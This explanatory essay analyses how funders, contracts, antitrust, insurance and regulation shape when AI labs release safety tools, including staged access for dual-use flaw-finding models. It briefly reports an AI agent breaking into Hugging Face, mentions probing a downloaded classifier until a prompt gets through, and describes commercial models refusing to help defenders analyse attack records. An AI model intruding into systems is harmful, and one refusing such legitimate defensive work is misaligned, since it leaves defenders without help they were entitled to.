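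The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the fund as one of the ways labs already work together through an intermediary. A shared fund spreads the cost of a tool over several beneficiaries, but the labs may cut their own research in response, as they may with government funding. A fund adds most when it brings in companies that were contributing nothing or supports work that none of them would do alone.

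DARPA, the US military's research agency, tied money more directly to release. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in August 2025, teams competed for prizes by building systems that automatically find and repair software flaws, and the finalists had to publish their code. The finalists were mostly from universities and security companies, and had less to lose by publishing than an AI lab that sells a similar service. The contest is therefore weak evidence of what would persuade such a lab to publish.

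In a buyout, the funder buys the rights to a tool that a lab already has and wants to keep to itself, then publishes it. Suppose only Lab A has the tool and *b* is 20. A would lose 5 by publishing, so it would accept any payment above 5. If A also earns 1 a year by selling access, that income is worth 10 at a discount rate of 0.1, and the minimum price rises to 15. Only A knows these figures, however, and it has an incentive to overstate them. A could also sell the current version and hold back its improvements for the next one.

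### Which developers to subsidise

Funders sometimes give AI developers cheap computing power instead of cash. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines who should receive this subsidy. In its model, developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

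Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. In the model, a 1% improvement in performance lowers safety by about θ%. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Making computing cheaper for identical developers then improves safety only if θ is below 1. If θ is 2, a developer that doubles the computing power it uses for each reduces its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29%.

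A large enough subsidy to just one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to race and can spend its subsidised computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the race is still close and the developer spends the money on performance.

When a funder can afford only a moderate subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ. If θ is high, meaning that performance gains make safety much harder, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping the weaker one, because two evenly matched developers would both cut corners on safety. But in one of the paper's high-θ examples, where the subsidised developer paid half price, subsidising nobody was safest. If θ is low, helping the weaker developer catch up can be better.

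Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire. It is safer if the other developer thinks safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If their views differ only a little, the subsidy can do more harm than good. If the careful developer is careful because it has more to lose from a disaster, Jensen and colleagues often found it safer to subsidise the reckless one. The subsidy gave the reckless developer less reason to cut corners, and its careful rival wouldn't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

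Jensen and colleagues couldn't prove these results mathematically, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that each pattern held. The model doesn't include a tool that one developer can give to another, so it doesn't determine which lab a funder should pay for a release. The results are still a reason for caution about paying in computing power, which a lab can use to build a stronger AI model, though making the payment due only on publication would at least ensure that the tool is released.

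### Pledges that bind only if others join

Labs that would all benefit from a tool could pay for it together, but each may fear being the only one to pay. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this problem with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident gains 900 if everyone helps build it and 950 if the others build it without him. If he works on a dike that never gets finished, he loses 100. He therefore has two reasons to stay at home, since he might get the dike without working and any work he did might be wasted.

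An assurance contract removes the risk of a wasted contribution, because a pledge binds only if enough people make one. If the contract requires everyone to join, it also removes the chance to free-ride. But residents may still fail to sign, because someone who expects a neighbour to refuse has nothing to gain from the effort of signing. If enough people stay away for this reason, the contract fails as they expected.

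Tabarrok, an economist, solved this with the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays each signer *F* if too few people sign and collects *S* from each signer if enough do. In the earlier example, four labs would each gain 3 from a tool that costs 5. An organiser could offer them a contract that needs all four signatures, with *S* at 1.5 and *F* at 0.5. A lab that expects the others to sign gains 1.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. A lab that expects another to refuse gains 0.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. Signing is best in either case, so all four sign. The organiser collects 6, spends 5 on the tool and keeps 1.

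Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) makes the same argument with a dollar example: a donor pays $80 for a public good worth $100 to him if the contract succeeds, and gets a bonus if it fails. It also reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the supply of public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok wrote that he and those two researchers had since tested the bonuses in the laboratory and found that they work. Because he invented the mechanism and these were laboratory tests, independent tests outside the laboratory would be stronger evidence.

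The contract is less reliable when the organiser doesn't know what the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok works through a case in which everyone's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. Everyone should then have it, yet an organiser who wants the highest profit sets terms that succeed only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these contracts usually can't raise much money because it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. AI labs are few and easy to find, but the many members of the public who would benefit from a safety tool are much harder to sign up. The contract would therefore probably raise only what the tool is worth to the labs.

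A conditional pledge can also cancel the competitive loss from release. Suppose two labs have different tools, each worth 20 to each lab, and *b* is 20. A lab that releases its tool alone loses 5. If both agree to publish on the same day, each gains 40 from the two tools and pays 5, for a net gain of 35. Each lab loses customers by publishing its own tool but regains them when its rival publishes. The labs have to agree that the tools are about equally valuable, but they don't have to trust each other to take turns over many years.

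*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies Tabarrok's idea to competing AI companies. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The paper proposes that the promise should bind only if every competitor signs. It adds this agreement to an existing model of an AI race, in which each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows the company down. The leading company chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it ahead.

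An example shows why companies might sign. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each company regards a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formulas, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Then suppose all the companies pledge half the prize to causes they regard as 20% as bad as a disaster. Winning matters less, so the leader's safety rises to 0.45. On a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and disaster 0, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, and a loser's from 0.05 to about 0.23. Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. They acknowledge that a winner with enough power might break its promise.

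For safety tools, a pledge to share profits would work by reducing *b*. If the lab that received a tool had to return half the profit it gained from its rival's customers, *b* would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the average wait from 7.5 years to four. But a competition regulator could soon question an agreement between two competitors to share their profits.

### Antitrust law

Joint release would help both labs in the running example. If they split the cost of 5 and published together, so that neither lost customers to the other, each would gain 17.5 immediately, instead of an expected 10. Felstead lists several possible collaborations that could produce or improve shared tools, such as testing each other's models, pooling computing power for safety work and setting common standards.

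Competition law may discourage labs from making such agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive that test.

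The antitrust risk is greatest when labs agree to hold something back. Felstead discusses a proposal under which all developers would pause work if one of their models failed a safety test. A contract between labs to do this could count as an illegal restriction of output. Having an independent auditor decide when to pause might improve the labs' legal position but wouldn't remove the risk. A developer that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement, and a pause required by law wouldn't break antitrust rules. By the same reasoning, an agreement to publish a filter together would carry less legal risk than an agreement not to launch new models until every lab has installed it.

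Each lab in the waiting game would like to know when its rival plans to release, but Felstead warns that exchanging projected release dates or pricing plans could make it easier for competitors to coordinate. A joint project on a safety tool would therefore need limits on what the engineers tell each other about their companies' products.

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

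- **Extend an existing research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research contracts. Partners that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses.
- **Create a specific exemption.** A 2015 law allowed companies to exchange information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust rules. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from advanced AI.
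- **Issue new guidelines.** The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The old ones presumed that some small collaborations were lawful, for instance those whose members held no more than 20% of a market. The leading AI labs would probably have been too large to benefit.
- **Ask in advance.** Labs can describe a planned collaboration to the Department of Justice, which may say that it doesn't intend to sue. It can also decline to answer, which might leave them more worried than before, and a favourable answer doesn't bind it later.

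New guidelines would be quicker than legislation, but private companies and individuals could still sue. These proposals reflect US law as of November 2025, and a lab that sells worldwide has to satisfy other countries' authorities too.

It is unclear how much antitrust law holds labs back from collaborating. Felstead's main evidence is that Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what the industry may do together. A company that cites the law might fear a lawsuit, or it might want an excuse not to share. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 without a special exemption. Clear guidance should lead to deeper collaboration within a year or two if fear of antitrust is the main obstacle, but guidance alone will change little if labs are protecting an advantage.

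### Funding shared research through insurance

An insurer that covers several labs gains when any of them has fewer accidents. Suppose the four labs that would each gain 3 from a tool costing 5 are all insured, and the gain comes entirely from lower claims. No lab has a reason to build the tool. One insurer covering all four would save 12, so it could pay for the tool and give it to them. If each lab had a different insurer, each insurer would save only 3, and the insurers would face the free-rider problem instead of the labs.

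This helps explain why Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual (one owned by its policyholders). He lists safety research and spreading safer technology among the ways insurers can reduce losses. He doesn't expect a suitable insurer to appear without help, so he wants governments to make developers insure against catastrophic risks. A developer couldn't meet this requirement with an insurer that served only that developer.

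Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout notes that some insurers have set premiums too low to win customers, and that some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. A mutual that covered the whole industry would have less need to compete for customers, but the labs it was supposed to discipline would own it.

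An insurer also benefits from a safety tool only through the claims it avoids paying. If a disaster would cost the public 1,000 and the policy covers only 100, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent the other 900. The insurer might not want the tool published, since it could share it with its policyholders alone. That would leave out small developers and anyone running a downloaded model. A funder that wanted open release might have to pay the insurer for it, much as it would pay a lab.

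### Standards, delays and taxes

A regulator can change release dates without paying anyone. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares four ways of doing this. The paper is an unreviewed preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete". It concerns AI systems that firms release too early, so its results need some adapting before they apply to safety tools.

In Qi's model, two firms each improve an AI system over time. The longer a firm works on its system, the better and less harmful it becomes, but the first firm to release takes a larger share of the market. In the main example, that share is 70%. Qi's figures for release time and total welfare, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

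| Policy | Release time | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| A tax equal to the expected harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Commitments that bind both firms | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| A minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |

The standard does best because neither firm can release until its system is good enough, so neither gains by hurrying. The tax makes a poor system expensive to release, but the first firm still gets 70% of the market, so the firms still have some reason to race. Commitments work if everyone can see a breach and the firm that breaks its word suffers for it. Otherwise both firms ignore them. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development when safety measures fell behind. He considers this direct confirmation of the model, but one company's decision is limited evidence for so strong a claim.

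Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes AI systems worse. A firm has to stop improving its system when it submits it for review, and he argues that firms therefore submit earlier to keep their place in the race. But the equations in his appendix don't support this. The waiting period reduces the value of going first and the value of going second by the same proportion, so the two values become equal at the same time as they would without it. Firms would still submit at 0.38, with systems of the same quality, and the public would get those systems later. Qi also says that his result would fail if firms could keep improving their systems during the review.

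The figures for no intervention also look doubtful. Qi has both firms release at 0.38, which by his formulas gives each a payoff of about 0.15. A firm that let its rival release first and waited until 2.40 would get about 0.21. So only one firm should release early, and the welfare figure is probably too low.

The argument for a quality standard also applies to safety tools when labs are racing. A funder that offers more than 15 in the running example can refuse to pay until the tool passes an independent test. But when labs are waiting for each other, a standard lengthens the delay. If compulsory testing raises the cost of release from 5 to 7, the average wait rises from 7.5 years to 10.6. The funder could prevent this increase by paying for the tests.

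Qi's result about the number of firms applies less well to safety tools. In his model, more competitors lead to an earlier release because the firms that lose the race have to divide the remaining 30% of the market. Under his formulas, the release time falls from 0.38 to about 0.17 when a third firm enters. In the basic waiting game, adding identical labs delays release because each lab has more rivals to rely on.

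A tax also has to work differently, because the harm comes from keeping a safety tool private. Suppose a regulator charges each lab a yearly fee, *f*, until one of them releases the tool. Waiting now costs the fee as well as the interest, so

λ = (*r*(*V* − *c* − *b*) + *f*) / (*c* + 2*b*).

When *b* is 5, a fee of 1 a year cuts the average wait from 7.5 years to 3.75, and a fee of 2 cuts it to 2.5. The fee costs the public nothing and doesn't give labs a reason to wait for a better offer. But the regulator has to know that the tool exists and works. A lab could avoid the fee by calling its tool an unfinished prototype, or by never building it.

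## When early release can do harm

In the earlier examples, early release does no damage. But a published tool may help attackers as well as defenders, and it may make rival labs feel safe enough to move faster. Preemption can lead a lab to release a tool before it is finished, but these two problems can arise even when the tool works perfectly.

### Tools that also help attackers

A system that finds software flaws is the clearest example of a dual-use tool, but other safety tools pose a milder risk. Someone who downloads a classifier, for instance, can try prompts against it in private until one gets through. Under staged access, a developer gives the tool to selected defenders before releasing it to the public, so they can repair their systems first.

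Security researchers faced a similar choice long before modern AI. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it, which warns attackers as well as users, or tell only the vendor, which may then delay the repair. In 2008, Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a coordinator who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to issue a patch to fix it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the best policy for society is a deadline that gives the vendor enough time to write the patch but still makes it hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

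The deadline protects users only if attackers don't already know about the flaw and are unlikely to find it before the vendor patches it. Users also need time to install the patch before attackers can use it to work out how to exploit the flaw. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI makes all these conditions less likely to hold. Many people can now search for the same flaw cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

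### How long a head start should last

Suppose a flaw-finding tool would cause 100 of avoidable harm if a lab published it today. If defenders get it first, they can repair their systems, and after *t* months the avoidable harm at public release is 100e^(−0.5*t*). Each month of delay costs 10, because everyone else goes without the tool. The total cost is

100e^(−0.5*t*) + 10*t*.

The first month of delay prevents about 39 units of harm, but the fourth prevents only about 9, less than the 10 lost by waiting that month. The best head start ends when the rate at which delay prevents harm falls to the rate of loss, 10 per month. This happens when 50e^(−0.5*t*) = 10, so *t* = 2 ln 5, or about 3.2 months.

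| Head start (months) | Avoidable harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 61 | 10 | 71 |
| 3.2 | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| 6 | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 120 | 120 |

A head start of more than about ten months is worse than none. Slower repairs don't always justify a longer wait. If defenders work half as fast, changing the 0.5 in the formula to 0.25, the best head start rises only to 3.7 months and the total harm rises to 77. If that number is 0.1 or less, the lab should publish at once, because even the first month of waiting prevents less harm than it causes. Funding repairs could therefore do more good than keeping the work secret for longer.

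### Why the order of access matters

In Landolt and colleagues' model, a lab has a new AI model that can find and exploit software flaws. It can publish the model, give it to defenders some weeks before the public, or withhold it. A defender and an attacker then compete over a small number of flaws for 48 weeks, and each can attempt one step a week.

The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Better AI raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw.

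Landolt and colleagues estimate these chances for several real models. With Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and then a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the chances are 22% and 14%. For a single flaw, their estimates imply the following average times:

| Lab's choice | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
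|---|---|---|
| Publish: both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Withhold: both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defender first: only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker finishes first on average whether or not the lab publishes the new model, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. The defender finishes first only if it gets the new model before the attacker does. So who gets access first can matter more than whether the lab eventually publishes.

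The full model gives similar results. When both sides always had the same AI, progress from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changed the defender's losses. With two flaws, the lab did best by giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the public, which returned the frequency of attacks to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start was about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also randomly varied their estimates for four successive model upgrades, and giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials.

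The 24-week figure is less reliable than the general result. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a lab, so they chose a value from the range in which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. The weekly chances came from GPT-5.1, which played the roles of five security experts and judged the evidence from published tests. The model also assumes that the defender can see everything the attacker does, which real defenders can't. Most importantly, it assumes that the attacker has to use the old AI until the lab publishes the new one.

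Mozilla, one of Anthropic's early partners for Mythos Preview, reportedly found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that a capable partner can make use of early access. It doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, or what happened to organisations without early access.

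### Who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops the assumption that attackers must wait for the lab to release a tool. A government agency or criminal group may steal the tool, train a copy on its answers or use a comparable foreign one. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. Restricting release could then delay defenders more than attackers.

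Commey's model has sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and a large, scattered population of defenders. A lab can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start, publish the tool with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. While access is restricted, sophisticated attackers and the defenders without access look for substitutes. In the model's illustrative baseline, finding one takes these attackers 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43 years.

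If the tool were restricted for a year, the attackers would have a 61% chance of finding a substitute in that time, and the defenders would have a 50% chance. Publishing the tool at the start would therefore raise the attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. But if attackers took five years on average to find a substitute and defenders only eight months, publication would add 82 points for the attackers and 22 for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers rarely have another source, so they gain the most from publication.

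A head start works only if the selected defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the head start in years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's baseline values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year head start 70%. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps, because attackers usually succeed first.

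Some evidence suggests that substitutes now arrive quickly. Commey cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the best downloadable models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. Some attackers might therefore have a comparable model before a 24-week head start ended, since that is about five and a half months. But the newer estimate rests partly on a handful of simulated networks, and an attacker needs time to put a downloaded model to use.

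When Commey compares all four policies, a head start followed by publication with safeguards narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards in his baseline. He then tries 2,048 other combinations of values. Immediate publication with safeguards is best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, because he chose the ranges of values. Permanent control is best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

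Safeguards on a downloadable model can be worth including because they deter casual misuse, even though an expert can remove them. But safeguards can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model running on their own computers. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, but this case suggests that a staged-access scheme needs a tested way for defenders to get help in an emergency.

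A lab's own incentives can also lead it to give defenders too short or too long a head start. Commey points out that restricted access earns a lab money whether or not it protects anyone, while the harm from misuse falls largely on other people. In the earlier example, a lab that counted only half the avoidable harm would wait 1.8 months instead of 3.2. If it counted all the harm but earned 5 a month from exclusive access, it would wait 4.6 months. Paying a lab to release a dual-use tool as early as possible could therefore backfire. A funder could instead tie the payment to a measure of repairs, such as the share of exposed systems that defenders have patched by the public release date.

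### When a safer developer takes more risk

Even a tool that is useless to attackers might do harm through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A driver with better brakes might go faster, and a lab that adopts a rival's auditing software might launch its next model sooner or put it to more dangerous uses.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls one version of this problem a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose deployment is worth 10 to a lab, and a disaster would cost the lab 100 and everyone else 900. The lab deploys the system if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If nobody else gains from deployment, society benefits only if the chance is below 1%. A tool that cuts the chance from 20% to 5% therefore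 leads the lab to deploy a system it would otherwise have shelved, at an expected net loss to society of 40.

The usual remedies for an externality apply here. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block deployments that are too risky for society. In the example, licensing would stop the lab from deploying the system at 5%, and everyone could still benefit from a better tool that brought the chance below 1%.

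Safety research can also help rivals directly by making their AI more capable. Guest and colleagues mention researchers who found a way for language models to handle longer texts and credited earlier work on how models function internally. They suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with people building safeguards, but concede that this often won't be appropriate, because outsiders couldn't check or improve the work. They also think such accidental help may matter little when so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

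### A race in which safety backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022; preliminary draft) studies risk compensation in a race between two countries. Each country can deploy a new technology now, wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a weaker version that it already knows how to use more safely. The strongest version gives a country the best chance of winning but is the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both countries. A country that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

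In one of the model's examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one country starts ahead. If a country's strongest version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, then in the safest equilibrium both countries hold back at first and deploy weaker versions if the trailing country catches up. The total chance of a disaster before the race ends is then about 4%.

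If researchers cut the risk of the strongest version to 15%, both countries use it immediately, and the total chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Even if researchers cut the risk to 5%, the total is slightly above 5%, which is still higher than before the improvement.

Better safety does reduce the total risk if the countries would have used their strongest versions anyway, which is more likely when each is desperate to keep the other from winning. Stafford and colleagues therefore don't recommend keeping safety research secret in general. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait until their work would reduce the risk substantially, or focus on making weaker versions safer so that countries choose those instead.

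A released tool might also help a trailing country catch up. In this model, that makes the race safer if the country was desperate and capable enough to gamble on a technology it barely understood. It makes the race more dangerous if the country had been too far behind to try, or didn't much mind losing.

Stafford and colleagues had weapons and similar technologies in mind, and AI labs aren't hostile countries. Their model also has only three levels of knowledge, so behaviour changes more abruptly in it than it would in practice. The model applies best to a lab that has held back a product because of a known danger that a new tool would reduce.

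### When the labs are already racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more favourable answer for labs that are already moving fast. In its model, three labs develop increasingly powerful AI, and a catastrophe at any of them would hurt all three. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. In the main version, it always uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage of development less dangerous.

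Each lab goes too fast because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and because arriving early improves its chance of leading the market. In the main example, the labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the pace for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

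Gan then makes each lab's safety research more productive, which is the part of his model closest to publishing a good safety tool. The labs respond by racing faster:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs keep the same pace | Chance after they speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Original level | 75% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 44% |

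Faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement, but the chance of catastrophe still falls in every case. In the last row, the labs have no computing power left to move into capability research, so they may want to speed up more than the model shows.

By contrast, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead of the others, and each lab's research would move all three forward, so each would take the full danger into account. Publishing only safety findings does not end the race for market leadership.

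This result assumes complete and immediate publication, and Gan notes that real releases fall short of it. Labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who can use what they publish. His model therefore doesn't show that publishing one powerful AI system would slow the race. His numbers are also illustrative. He took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed several other values.

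The two models give different results on risk compensation mainly because their competitors start from different positions. In Stafford and colleagues' example, danger holds the countries back, so reducing it removes their reason for caution. Gan's labs are already racing despite the danger, and each gains less from speeding up than a lab that had been standing still would. A safety tool is therefore most likely to backfire when fear of an accident is the main thing keeping a dangerous product off the market.

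### The least careful developer

Shared tools can also reduce the danger from the least careful developer, who may pose most of the risk. Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident this year and a careless one has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 21.6%. A tool that halves both risks cuts that chance to 10.9%. Even if the careful lab then takes enough extra risk to return to 2%, the chance rises only to 11.8%.

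If only the careful lab installs the tool, however, the total falls only to 20.8%. The careless lab may also compensate for the added safety more than the careful one does. If the tool halves the chance of an accident per deployment and the lab responds by deploying twice as many systems, the expected number of accidents stays the same. If the tool cuts the chance by 20%, deploying 25% more systems cancels the benefit.

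To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to know how much the tool reduces accidents under fixed conditions, which labs adopt it, and how those labs change their behaviour afterwards. A lab that saves three weeks of testing could use them for further tests or launch three weeks earlier. Launch dates alone wouldn't show whether the tool caused a lab to launch sooner, because labs that are already about to speed up may also be the most eager to adopt new tools. A fairer test would give the tool to randomly chosen product teams several months before others, then compare the teams' testing time, the permissions they give their AI systems and their rates of serious faults. It would also have to include careless developers, since results from the most cautious lab would be of little use in predicting the behaviour of the one that poses most of the danger.
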